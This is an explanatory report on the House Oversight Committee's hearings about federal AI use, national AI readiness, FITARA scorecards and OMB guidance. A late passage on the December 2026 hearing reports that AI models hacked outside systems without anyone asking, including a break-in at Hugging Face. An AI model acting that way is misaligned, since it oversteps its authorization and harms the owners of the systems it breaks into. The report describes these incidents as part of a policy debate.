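# House Oversight Committee hearings on federal AI use and AI readiness

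## What is the House Oversight Committee, and what can it do about AI?

The Committee on Oversight and Government Reform is the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. It monitors how executive branch agencies spend money, hire people, buy things and keep records. Since 2018 its hearings have also covered how those agencies use artificial intelligence and whether the country is ready for it. The committee cannot give agencies orders, but it can influence them by questioning officials in public, demanding documents and sending bills to the full House.

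Older documents refer to the committee by other names. The House created it in 1927 as the Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments, and has since called it Government Operations (from 1952), Government Reform (by 1999), Oversight and Government Reform (2007), Oversight and Reform (2019) and Oversight and Accountability (2023). The 2007 name returned in January 2025 with a new set of House rules. The Congressional Research Service, the research office that briefs members of Congress, describes those rules in *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025).

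### Wide inquiries, narrower laws

The committee can investigate almost any subject, including those that belong to other committees. It writes legislation on far fewer subjects: the civil service, federal procurement, public records, the census, the postal service and the general management of government.

The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025), in force until January 2027, let some subcommittees investigate subjects on which they cannot legislate. The subcommittee on health care and financial services may investigate banking, food safety and tax policy, but it can legislate only on the Office of National Drug Control Policy. The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, or IT subcommittee, can both investigate and legislate on information security, privacy and the management of technology across the government.

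The committee can question the head of an AI company, but a bill telling that company how to test its models would go mostly to other committees, such as Energy and Commerce. A bill on how the Department of Veterans Affairs should buy or check an AI system would fall under Oversight's jurisdiction. The AI in Government Act of December 2020, for example, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, to issue guidance on their use of AI.

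The committee has not always had an IT subcommittee. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired it from 2015 to January 2019 and held the committee's early AI hearings there. It ended after Democrats took over the House in 2019, and its work moved to the Subcommittee on Government Operations under Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat. Republicans brought the IT subcommittee back in 2023 under Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who put AI on its agenda.

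### The tools

Hearings are the committee's most visible tool. Members receive a memorandum on the hearing's purpose and witnesses at least three days ahead. Witnesses submit written statements, normally take an oath, and then answer questions from members, who get five minutes each and alternate by party. Five minutes is short for a technical subject, but the chair can allow extended questioning by members or staff of up to 30 minutes a side.

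Both parties choose witnesses, but the majority has more control. Since 1971, House rules have entitled the minority party to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of its members on the panel ask before the hearing ends. The minority rarely needs to invoke this rule because the majority nearly always agrees to invite someone the minority has picked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The chair still sets the date and can add as many majority witnesses as they want. The House Oversight Committee's *Unlocking Government Efficiency Through IT Modernization* (2025) covers an IT subcommittee hearing on April 29, 2025, where three witnesses had been senior technology officials in the first Trump administration. The Democrats had one witness, Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at two consumer protection agencies. This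 imbalance matters to anyone using the transcripts as a sample of expert opinion.

Between hearings, members of either party can write letters to agencies, but the recipients don't have to answer. In July 2022, the Government Operations subcommittee wrote to agencies' chief information officers (CIOs), the officials in charge of their technology, and asked them to justify keeping their remaining data centers open. At the April 2025 hearing, Shontel Brown of Ohio, the subcommittee's ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), mentioned "multiple letters" that Democrats had sent the administration about the safety of sensitive data.

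A subpoena obliges people to answer. House rules let a committee demand testimony and whatever documents it considers necessary, as the law firm Covington notes in *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). The Oversight Committee's rules let its chair, who comes from the majority party, issue subpoenas. After consulting the ranking member, the chair can also order depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath outside a hearing. The committee's use of subpoenas has varied with politics. Dan Burton, a Republican chair, issued 1,052 subpoenas without Democratic consent between 1997 and 2002, many of them about President Clinton. From 2003 to 2005, with a Republican in the White House, the committee sent the administration three subpoenas.

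Members who want an independent check on what agencies tell them can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, to do an audit. GAO collects records from agencies, publishes findings with recommendations, and sends specialists to testify.

At a meeting called a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. Subcommittees can also hold markups and report the results to the full committee. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) describes a markup on May 20, 2026, at which members advanced bills on the performance of federal agencies. After a committee advances a bill, the House and the Senate must still pass it.

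### Ten years of report cards

The committee has used these tools most persistently on the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) of December 2014, which Connolly wrote with Darrell Issa, a California Republican. The law gave CIOs more control over technology budgets and purchases. It also pushed agencies to close surplus data centers, look for savings across their systems, build software in small steps and publicly rate the risk of big projects. In the hearing printed as the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Information Technology Reform Act's (FITARA) Role in Reducing IT Acquisition* (2015), Connolly argued that an earlier law, the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, had fallen short because "nobody was watching its implementation".

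The committee responded by grading the agencies. Members of both parties agreed on four measures: data center consolidation, savings from reviews of IT holdings, incremental development, and openness about risk. GAO gathered the figures, largely from the agencies' own reports, and scored 24 agencies. The committee's *House Oversight and Government Reform FITARA Implementation Scorecard* (2015) gave no As, two Bs (Commerce and the General Services Administration), five Cs, fourteen Ds and three Fs (Education, Energy and NASA). Mark Meadows, then chair of the Government Operations subcommittee, had heard that some of these grades gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

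Connolly had reason to be impatient about data centers. The government had set out to halve the 1,600 it knew of, but agencies kept finding more, until the count reached roughly 8,700.

Later grades come from Nextgov's *No Agency Gets an A in Latest FITARA Scorecard* (2016), Connolly's opening statement in the House Oversight Committee's *FITARA 14.0* (2022), and FedScoop's *FITARA scorecard sees sweeping improvements*, which covers the September 2024 scorecard.

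| Scorecard | Agencies with an A | Change since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 0 | first edition |
| December 2016 | 0 | 12 rose, 1 fell |
| July 2022 | 1 | 1 rose, 8 fell |
| September 2024 | 12 | 18 rose |

These numbers don't reliably show how much federal technology improved, because the subcommittee kept changing what it graded. It dropped the measure for closing data centers once every agency had an A. Cybersecurity grades fell sharply in July 2022, partly because the Biden administration had stopped publishing the goals they were based on. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Float FITARA Changes as Scores Get Dragged Down by Missing Data* (2022) reports that the CIOs also complained about the missing data. Jody Hice, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, counted ten agencies failing on cybersecurity and thought the grades had little value because of the missing data.

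Grades fell again in February 2024, which MeriTalk's *Agency IT Grades Slump on 17th FITARA Scorecard* attributes at least partly to changes in the categories. They rose sharply seven months later. Five agencies went from F to A in cloud computing, one of the new categories, according to MeriTalk's *Cloud, Cyber, EIS Work Figure Heavily in FITARA Grade Jumps*. That grade measured how many procurement requirements an agency had met, such as having service agreements in place. An agency can meet those requirements in months, while replacing a benefits system takes years.

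Agencies' actions are better evidence. When the subcommittee began grading whom CIOs report to, 12 of the 24 CIOs did not report to the head or deputy head of their agency. By July 2022, only two did not. Vaughn Noga, the CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency, testified that he used the results to set priorities and investments. GovCIO Media's *Congressman Continues Push for Federal IT Overhaul* reported in March 2019 on a speech in which Hurd said he was "at first suspicious" of the idea but credited its steady focus on a few things that mattered.

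GAO put the savings from FITARA at $31.4 billion by September 2024. That is perhaps 3 or 4 percent of the government's technology spending over the decade, which ran from $80 billion to $100 billion a year.

The routine of a scorecard and a hearing twice a year ended in 2023, when the new Republican majority chose not to continue it. Connolly, now in the minority, could not call a hearing, so he published the grades himself and invited agency officials to roundtables. "We could not allow a lapse in the scorecard," he said at the first roundtable, which took place without Republicans, according to Washington Technology's *Connolly releases new FITARA scores without usual committee hearing* (2023). When asked the following February why there was still no hearing, he said "Nancy Mace won't have one", according to Government Executive's *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing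 for IT acquisition reform* (2024).

The September 2024 edition was the last. Connolly had wanted a future edition to grade agencies on hiring and keeping qualified AI staff, which he called "a good place to start on AI". He became ranking member of the full committee in January 2025, announced in April that he was stepping back, and died on May 21.

James Walkinshaw, his former chief of staff and now a member of the committee, also wants to revive the scorecard. At a MeriTalk event in December 2025, he said that he and Suhas Subramanyam, another Virginia Democrat, had discussed a modernized version with stronger AI and cybersecurity categories. He added that, ideally, a statute would require agencies to compile the data. That would remove the weakness that undermined the 2022 cybersecurity grades. He was still asking for a revival in November 2026, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Walkinshaw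 wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot*.

### Old systems, and why they matter for AI

A bad grade could embarrass an agency but didn't provide money for a new system. Congress tried to address funding in the Modernizing Government Technology Act of 2017. Replacement projects run for several years and cost the most at the start, so they fit poorly into yearly budgets. The act therefore set up a central Technology Modernization Fund, which agencies apply to with a business case. Margie Graves, a former deputy federal CIO, told the April 2025 hearing that the fund's selection criteria followed venture capital practice and that applicants had to show a plan with milestones, the right staff and a financial return. The act also let agencies set up their own working capital funds for technology.

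Repayment became contentious. Hice said in 2022 that the fund was designed for agencies to retire old systems and return the savings, which could then pay for other projects. He accused the Biden administration of waiving repayment and running a "slush fund". Despite the dispute, Mace and Connolly together reintroduced a bill in April 2025 to reform the fund and extend its life.

The share of federal IT spending that goes to old systems has barely changed in a decade. Hurd said in 2015 that 80 percent went on outdated systems, and Mace said in 2025 that almost 80 percent of a budget now above $100 billion went on running and maintaining what agencies already had. The two descriptions differ a little, but both leave about a fifth for anything new, including AI. Mace cited a system that processes about 20 million student aid applications a year. It is older than the Department of Education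 and is written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s that few young programmers learn.

Scattered data is the other obstacle. An AI tool that helps staff check a benefit claim may need the claimant's history from one agency's aging database and an earnings record from another's. If the two have different formats and legal restrictions, someone has to connect them before the tool is of much use. Maria Roat, another former deputy federal CIO, saw great promise in AI, including for modernization itself, but said at the same hearing that agencies must first remove barriers to sharing information while keeping it secure and private. Brown worried that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, might be putting sensitive data at risk and driving out the experts who protect it.

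### Who is in charge

James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired the committee since January 2023. Robert Garcia of California has been ranking member since June 2025. Mace chairs the IT subcommittee, with Brown as ranking member.

Democrats won the House on November 3, 2026, with at least 258 of the 435 seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Garcia will become chairman in January 2027 and take over the subpoena power. His whole statement on election night, in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026), was "Lawyer up." The release lists his targets as the Trump family, corporate corruption, abuses in immigration enforcement and the Epstein files, but not AI. The IT subcommittee is also not certain to survive, given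 what happened to it the last time Democrats took over.

Newhouse (2026), in *Good government groups see an opening to rebuild — and reform — agency oversight*, reports that experts at several nonprofits want government oversight strengthened in general, in addition to investigations. Much will depend on GAO, which supplied the data for every scorecard. President Trump's nominee to lead GAO, Eric Ueland, helped oversee the administration's resistance to the agency's inquiries. A Senate committee has advanced his nomination, and the full Senate is preparing to vote on it by the end of the year.

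## What has the committee been told about the country's readiness for AI?

Since 2018, witnesses have told the committee that the United States leads in AI but lacks research money, trained people and usable government data. Their advice on regulation has changed more. In 2018 they mostly asked Congress to regulate lightly, but by December 2026 one witness wanted Congress to make companies test their strongest models before release.

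### Hurd's three hearings

Will Hurd opened a series of hearings called "Game Changers" in February 2018 to learn how the United States could remain the world leader in AI.

| Date in 2018 | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | The technology and its uses | Amir Khosrowshahi (Intel), Charles Isbell (Georgia Tech), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Ian Buck (Nvidia) |
| March 7 | AI in the federal government | John Everett (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency), Keith Nakasone (General Services Administration), James Kurose (National Science Foundation), Douglas Maughan (Department of Homeland Security) |
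| April 18 | Public policy | Gary Shapiro (Consumer Technology Association), Jack Clark (OpenAI), Terah Lyons (Partnership on AI), Ben Buchanan (Harvard) |

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), the transcript of the first hearing, Buck asked for more research funding, more use of AI by agencies and open access to federal data. He said that agencies had made $144 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2016, while PayPal had halved its fraud rate with AI. Khosrowshahi also wanted more research money and endorsed a bill to publish the government's non-sensitive data. Both men's companies sold chips to AI researchers, but the two witnesses who did not represent chip sellers also wanted more funding. When Robin Kelly of Illinois, the ranking member, asked how much the government should spend each year, none of the witnesses had a figure ready, though Etzioni suggested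 "much more than China".

Khosrowshahi asked for a "light touch" on regulation, and Etzioni repeated the phrase. Etzioni thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, because nobody could say where ordinary software stopped and AI began. For example, he wanted rules about what a talking Barbie could learn from a child and share.

Isbell and Etzioni disagreed about transparency. Isbell wanted people to be able to inspect an algorithm's data and get reasons for its decisions. He said it is useful to know that a medical AI learned to detect heart attacks mostly from men's data. Etzioni warned against requiring transparency by law. He asked members whether they would want their child diagnosed by a system that was easy to understand and 80 percent accurate or by an opaque one that was 99 percent accurate.

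Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked when a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a person must tell from conversation alone whether they are talking to a human or a machine. Khosrowshahi said 20 years or more, and Buck said decades. Etzioni agreed about human-level intelligence but expected machines to pass the test much sooner, because it is partly a test of human gullibility. He was right about the test, as Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego found in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The people who advised regulating lightly thought more general AI was a long way off.

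At the second hearing, in March, Hurd set out two aims for AI in government, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. AI should make people's dealings with agencies faster, cheaper and more secure, and it should save money while improving services, which he hoped would restore some trust in government. He admitted that he had expected to find little AI in use. Kelly was more worried about research. The president's budget proposed cutting research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent, when the National Science Foundation was spending only about $120 million a year on core AI research.

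According to the House Oversight Committee's notice, the April hearing addressed the government's role in dealing with bias, privacy and foreign competition. Buchanan, later an AI adviser in the Biden White House, wanted companies to build stronger privacy safeguards into their systems. Shapiro, who spoke for the consumer electronics industry, preferred separate rules for separate uses.

### "Rise of the Machines"

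In their September 2018 white paper, *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly organized what they had heard around four concerns: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use.

Estimates of how many jobs automation threatened varied widely. One Oxford study put 47 percent of US employment at risk, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found a high risk for about 14 percent of jobs across its members. Hurd and Kelly did not choose between the estimates, but recommended more education and retraining, which would be useful in either case. On privacy, they wanted agencies to check how existing laws applied to AI and update their regulations where necessary.

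Hurd and Kelly gave firmer advice on bias. The news organization ProPublica had investigated software that some judges used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hurd and Kelly concluded that any agency using AI for consequential decisions about people should make sure the algorithms were "accountable and inspectable". Their recommendation was close to Isbell's, though they applied it only to government.

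The committee was told to expect malicious uses of AI, including larger and better-targeted cyberattacks and fake videos of people saying things they had never said. It heard few proposals for dealing with them. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the recommendation that the government should consider how AI could do harm and prepare for it.

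They thought regulators should first check whether existing rules covered a risk, and add new ones only where those fell short. They wanted a widely accepted way to measure the safety of AI products before any new regulation. They also asked for steady increases in research spending and for prize competitions like DARPA's desert race for driverless cars. No car got further than 7.5 miles in the first race, but five finished a 132-mile course eighteen months later. The open data bill became law in January 2019.

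The warning about China got the most attention. China's spending on research and development had risen 200 percent between 2000 and 2015, and the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, expected it to pass America's by the end of 2018. These figures covered all research, from medicine to aircraft, but Roll Call's *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* presented them in its headline as a forecast about AI. The forecast was wrong even for research as a whole, because the board later put US spending in 2019 at $656 billion and China's at $526 billion.

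Hurd and Kelly returned to the subject in 2020 with a resolution on a national AI strategy, covering the workforce, national security, research and ethics. They prepared it with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A House resolution of this kind can record the chamber's opinion and serve as a basis for later bills. It doesn't go to the Senate or the president and, unlike the AI in Government Act, can't spend money or bind an agency.

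Hurd left Congress in January 2021 and joined OpenAI's board that May. He left the board in 2023, the year he ran for president.

### "My brief answer is no"

Nancy Mace made AI the subject of the revived IT subcommittee's first hearing, on March 8, 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The hearing's title was a question about whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". In her opening statement, Mace called for AI to be ethical, transparent and beneficial to all, and for a legal framework to hold companies accountable. She then said that ChatGPT had written the entire statement. The demonstration worked because the text was generic enough to open almost any hearing on technology.

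Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed three principles for online platforms, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023):

- Platforms should know where content came from and be able to tell their users.
- They should know who their users are, even if they don't reveal it to others.
- They should publish how their algorithms work, and the authorities should hold them to it.

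The last of these is the hardest to apply to AI. A social network can publish its rules for ranking posts, but Schmidt told members that nobody yet understood exactly how large language models worked. His second principle carries a risk, since a platform that knows its users' identities can be hacked or forced to reveal them.

Schmidt's testimony on government staffing was more directly about readiness. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which gave Congress a long list of recommendations in 2021. He told Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, that about half had been adopted and that the largest omission was a civilian academy that would train people in technology in return for government service. He didn't think agencies would get the technical staff they needed without something like it.

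Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor who later joined OpenAI, described an AI "supply chain". A few companies at the top can afford to train large models. Many others build products on those models, such as a hiring tool that screens résumés using ChatGPT's ability to summarize text. If the original model is biased or suddenly goes offline, every product that depends on it may have the same problem. When a résumé screener rejects someone unfairly, it is hard to say whether the model's developer, the company that adapted it or the employer should be liable. Mądry also expected the companies at the top to gain power over how everyone else used AI.

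Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, hoped that the cost of the equipment would at least keep AI away from criminals. Schmidt said it wouldn't, because although training a model is very expensive, anyone who gets hold of the finished model can run it on a laptop.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, gave the most direct answer on whether the country was ready for AI: "My brief answer is no." She said the country lacked safeguards, laws, public education and expertise within government. Her examples of harm included hiring systems that put disabled people at a disadvantage, inaccurate health predictions for patients of color, and wrongful arrests after biased facial recognition. She worried that one system's mistake would become another's input, so that a person could lose a job, a loan and an apartment and no one could trace the cause. She wanted Congress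 to legislate and OMB to issue its overdue guidance for agencies. When Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked if it was too late for safeguards, she said it was not.

Gerald Connolly said Congress had let social media companies grow with almost no regulation, and he "wouldn't bet the farm" on it moving quickly on AI. Mądry said that was exactly what worried him. He suggested that the government start asking companies what they were building and why in the meantime.

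Mace closed by predicting that within five years, if not already, "AI will be programming AI". Her prediction came true more than a year early. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. After studying Anthropic's internal data, the independent evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

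### Two hearings on deepfakes

At the same hearing Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, described scammers who used AI to imitate a relative's voice and beg for money. Mace then held two hearings on deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The first, on November 8, 2023, covered the technology and its use in fraud, politics and pornography. The second, on March 12, 2024, focused on victims. Dorota Mani testified about her daughter, who was 14 when boys at her New Jersey high school used AI to make nude pictures of girls they knew. John Shehan of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children said his organization had received 4,700 reports in 2023 of child sexual abuse material involving generative AI.

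Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating images, argued for provenance labels. These are records attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was edited. They can help a newspaper prove that a photograph is real, but they do little for a girl like Mani's daughter. Her classmates had no reason to label their fakes, and such pictures hurt even when everyone knows they are fake. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS was concerned about privacy, because a label that identifies who filmed a video could endanger someone recording abuses by police or soldiers.

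Criminal penalties address the act itself, but prosecutors must prove who did it, the culprits may be children, and an overly broad law could cover satire protected by the First Amendment. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, preferred enforcing existing laws and filling specific gaps. Civil suits let victims seek damages without waiting for a prosecutor, but victims have to identify the culprit and pay a lawyer. Suing the platform is even harder because Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects it from most claims over what its users post.

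The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act came through Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, rather than House Oversight. It punishes publishing an image or threatening to, but not making one. In April 2026, William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, was still asking whether using someone's likeness to create pornographic images should be illegal, according to Newsday.

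### From the AI Action Plan to AI-led hacks

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed removing regulations to speed up AI development, building more data centers, increasing the power supply, and promoting American AI abroad. The known hearings named after the plan took place in the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, not in Oversight.

The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) reports that Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, praised the plan at the IT subcommittee's hearing on September 17, 2025, and asked Congress to stop states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, many of them conflicting, and she said small companies could not keep up. Her predecessor Shapiro had asked in 2018 for rules tailored to each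 use of AI. States were now writing such rules, and the association wanted a pause until Congress produced a single national framework. CADE's *US lawmakers debate promise and risks of artificial intelligence* reports that the experts wanted this framework to protect workers and consumers as well as encourage growth.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was more concerned with how little time was left. He cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled every four to seven months for six years. The latest model could handle tasks that took an engineer 2 hours and 17 minutes, so after two more doublings, in 8 to 14 months, models would be able to handle tasks that took a full working day. They have since reached that level. Hammond also expected AI to speed up AI research itself, and he wanted the government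 to monitor the most capable models in real time. He quoted Jack Clark, who had testified for OpenAI in 2018 and then co-founded Anthropic, and who now expected transformative AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. The experts at Hurd's first hearing had talked of decades.

By the roundtable of April 16, 2026, members of both parties were openly anxious. Two other subcommittees, on economic growth and on military and foreign affairs, hosted it. In the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), Burlison, who chaired the economic growth panel, described it as an informal discussion of how America could win the competition with China. Newsday reports that the discussion soon turned to other fears. Anthropic had just restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican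 and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research".

The hearing of December 2, 2026 followed six months in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others hacked outside systems, in many cases without any person asking them to. In one case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) lists the IT and economic growth subcommittees for the hearing.

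White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Burlison wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones". Hurd and Kelly had recommended starting with the same question eight years earlier. This time, at least one clear answer was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the act, a party commits a crime only if it intends to get into a computer without authorization, and Johnson (2026) points out in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that in many of these incidents no person had that intent.

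Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, thought existing law could address much of the problem. People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs, he said, and the law could hold them responsible for doing so carelessly. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission to investigate developers' security practices. If that gave companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes, he was open to a new legal duty to reduce grave risks.

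Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted the law to require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. An investigation under Chilson's approach would usually begin after something had gone wrong, whereas a test before release might prevent it. Burlison objected that Congress could take two or three years to write a rule, by which time the technology might be entirely different. That is a good argument against rules about particular techniques, but a much weaker one against a duty to test and report, which would apply to whatever a company built next.

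Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the committee that a 2022 law meant to make companies report serious cyberattacks to the government was still not in effect. Until the law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, took effect, he said, officials would see private sector incidents only "in some soda straw way".

Democrats at the hearing promised to investigate AI companies once they took control of the House in January. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies whose models could carry out such hacks "have to be responsible for securing the systems they operate". Mace suggested that private organizations might have to lead on cybersecurity.

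## How has the committee tried to set rules for AI in federal agencies?

The committee's main success in setting AI rules is the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to give agencies guidance on using AI. OMB finished that guidance two and a half years late. In March 2024 the committee voted 36–3 for a bill that would have put much more detailed rules into law, but the full House never voted on it. Most of the rules therefore come from OMB memoranda, which any administration can rewrite, as the Trump administration did in April 2025.

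### The AI in Government Act

Four senators introduced the first version on September 26, 2018, the day after Hurd and Kelly released their white paper, MeriTalk reported. They were Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Kamala Harris of California, and Republicans Cory Gardner of Colorado and Rob Portman of Ohio. The bill died when that Congress ended. The senators reintroduced it in May 2019, and on the same day Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows introduced a matching bill in the House.

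According to LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020*, the committee marked up the bill in December 2019, and the House passed it by voice vote on September 14, 2020. The Senate never voted on it separately. Instead, Congress included the text in the spending law of December 27, 2020.

The House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), was short and friendly. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, cited a Deloitte estimate that automation could save the government up to $41 billion a year in staff time. He also pointed out that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI promoted research and training but set no rules for agencies' own use. McNerney thought agencies needed expert help, published plans and a way to recruit specialists.

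The act, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, gave one duty to each of three bodies:

- The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, had to run an AI Center of Excellence to advise agencies and share what they learned. Its mandate would expire after five years.
- OMB had to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI, removing obstacles to its use, and finding and reducing discrimination. Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following it, or to state in writing that it neither used AI nor expected to.
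- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources office, had to identify the skills AI jobs require, create or update a job category for them, count the people in such jobs, and forecast how many each agency would need in two and five years.

The 2018 bill had also included a federal AI advisory board. Senator Brian Schatz's office still listed the board when it announced that the act was about to pass, but the enacted text doesn't include one. The act also sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

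### "We will get there"

OMB had 180 days to publish a draft for comment and 270 days to issue the final version.

| Guidance | Due | Issued | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | June 25, 2021 | November 1, 2023 | 2 years, 4 months |
| Final (M-24-10) | September 23, 2021 | March 28, 2024 | 2 years, 6 months |

At an IT subcommittee hearing on September 14, 2023, Mace said OMB was "more than 2 years behind schedule" (House Oversight Committee, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). That was true of the draft, but the final version would not be two years late for another nine days. She was right to blame the Biden administration, since both deadlines fell after it took office. OPM had published a list of AI skills that July, but its deadline for the whole workforce assessment had passed in June 2022. Mace said OPM still hadn't worked out how many employees had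 AI skills or how many more the government needed.

She asked Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, why the guidance had stalled. Prabhakar said that OMB was working on it in a focused way and that "we will get there", but gave no date. OMB published the draft seven weeks later.

Mace's best evidence that the problem went beyond one memo was a Stanford white paper from December 2022, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho had checked whether agencies were carrying out the AI in Government Act and two Trump executive orders on AI. They could publicly verify that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Some agencies may have done work they never published, so this doesn't prove they ignored the rest. But several requirements were to publish something, and agencies that hadn't published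 it had failed to meet them. Many agencies had not posted the use-case inventory, the public list of their AI applications that the second order required. Mace noted that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had posted one but left out an important facial recognition program. Prabhakar called the inventories "very much work in progress".

The other two witnesses explained how they managed AI without the guidance. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, defined modern AI as "statistics at scale", meaning that a system learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict. He said every model will therefore sometimes be wrong, so an agency must plan for errors in each use separately. If software labels a school bus as a truck, a person must be able to catch the mistake and correct the system. William Timmons asked how that would work with a swarm of armed drones,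 whose advantage is that they act faster than people can. Martell answered that troops would train with a system, testing it repeatedly until they knew when it failed, and that whoever chose to deploy it would be responsible. His answer implies that people may not be able to correct an error in time, even though someone would be responsible for it.

Eric Hysen, whom DHS had named its first chief AI officer that day, described a model that flagged a car's unusual pattern of border crossings. An officer sent the car for inspection, and colleagues found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, strongly opposed using AI to enforce laws and worried that it would dull officers' instincts. Hysen assured him that officers used the software only for advice and made the decisions themselves.

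Members also wanted to know whether agency staff understood what they were buying. In October 2022 Congress passed the AI Training Act, which requires OMB to train the employees who buy technology and manage programs on AI's abilities and risks. In 2023 the committee approved Mace and Gerald Connolly's AI Training Expansion Act, which would have extended the training to more of the executive branch, but it did not become law.

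### Too much caution or too little?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and OMB released its draft memo two days later. The order gave more than 50 federal bodies about 150 tasks. It required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it directed agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The draft memo covered agencies' own AI and would have required them to take extra precautions with any system that could affect people's rights or safety.

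The IT subcommittee held a hearing on both documents on December 6, the day after the comment period on the draft closed. All five witnesses called the order a good start (House Oversight Committee, *White House Policy on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024), but they disagreed about whether the government was more likely to use AI badly or to adopt it too slowly.

Samuel Hammond thought slow adoption was the greater danger. He said AI would increase the demands on agencies whether or not they used it. If it sped up drug discovery tenfold, for example, the Food and Drug Administration would have ten times as many drugs to review. Activists could use AI to submit huge numbers of well-written comments on a proposed regulation, and officials would have to read and answer them all. He worried that the order's attention to "hypothetical harms" would hold agencies back. He wanted Congress to find out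 which federal jobs AI could do or assist, and to pay for training, hiring and new systems.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard and the Democrats' witness, replied that the harms were real and cited a kidney allocation algorithm that discriminated against Black patients. She said that before adopting AI for a high-risk purpose, an agency should show that it would work better than spending the same money on improving the existing system, and should test the AI for bias in the setting where it would be used. Her first condition is more unusual, because agencies generally compare a new tool with the old process as it stands, which makes almost any investment look good.

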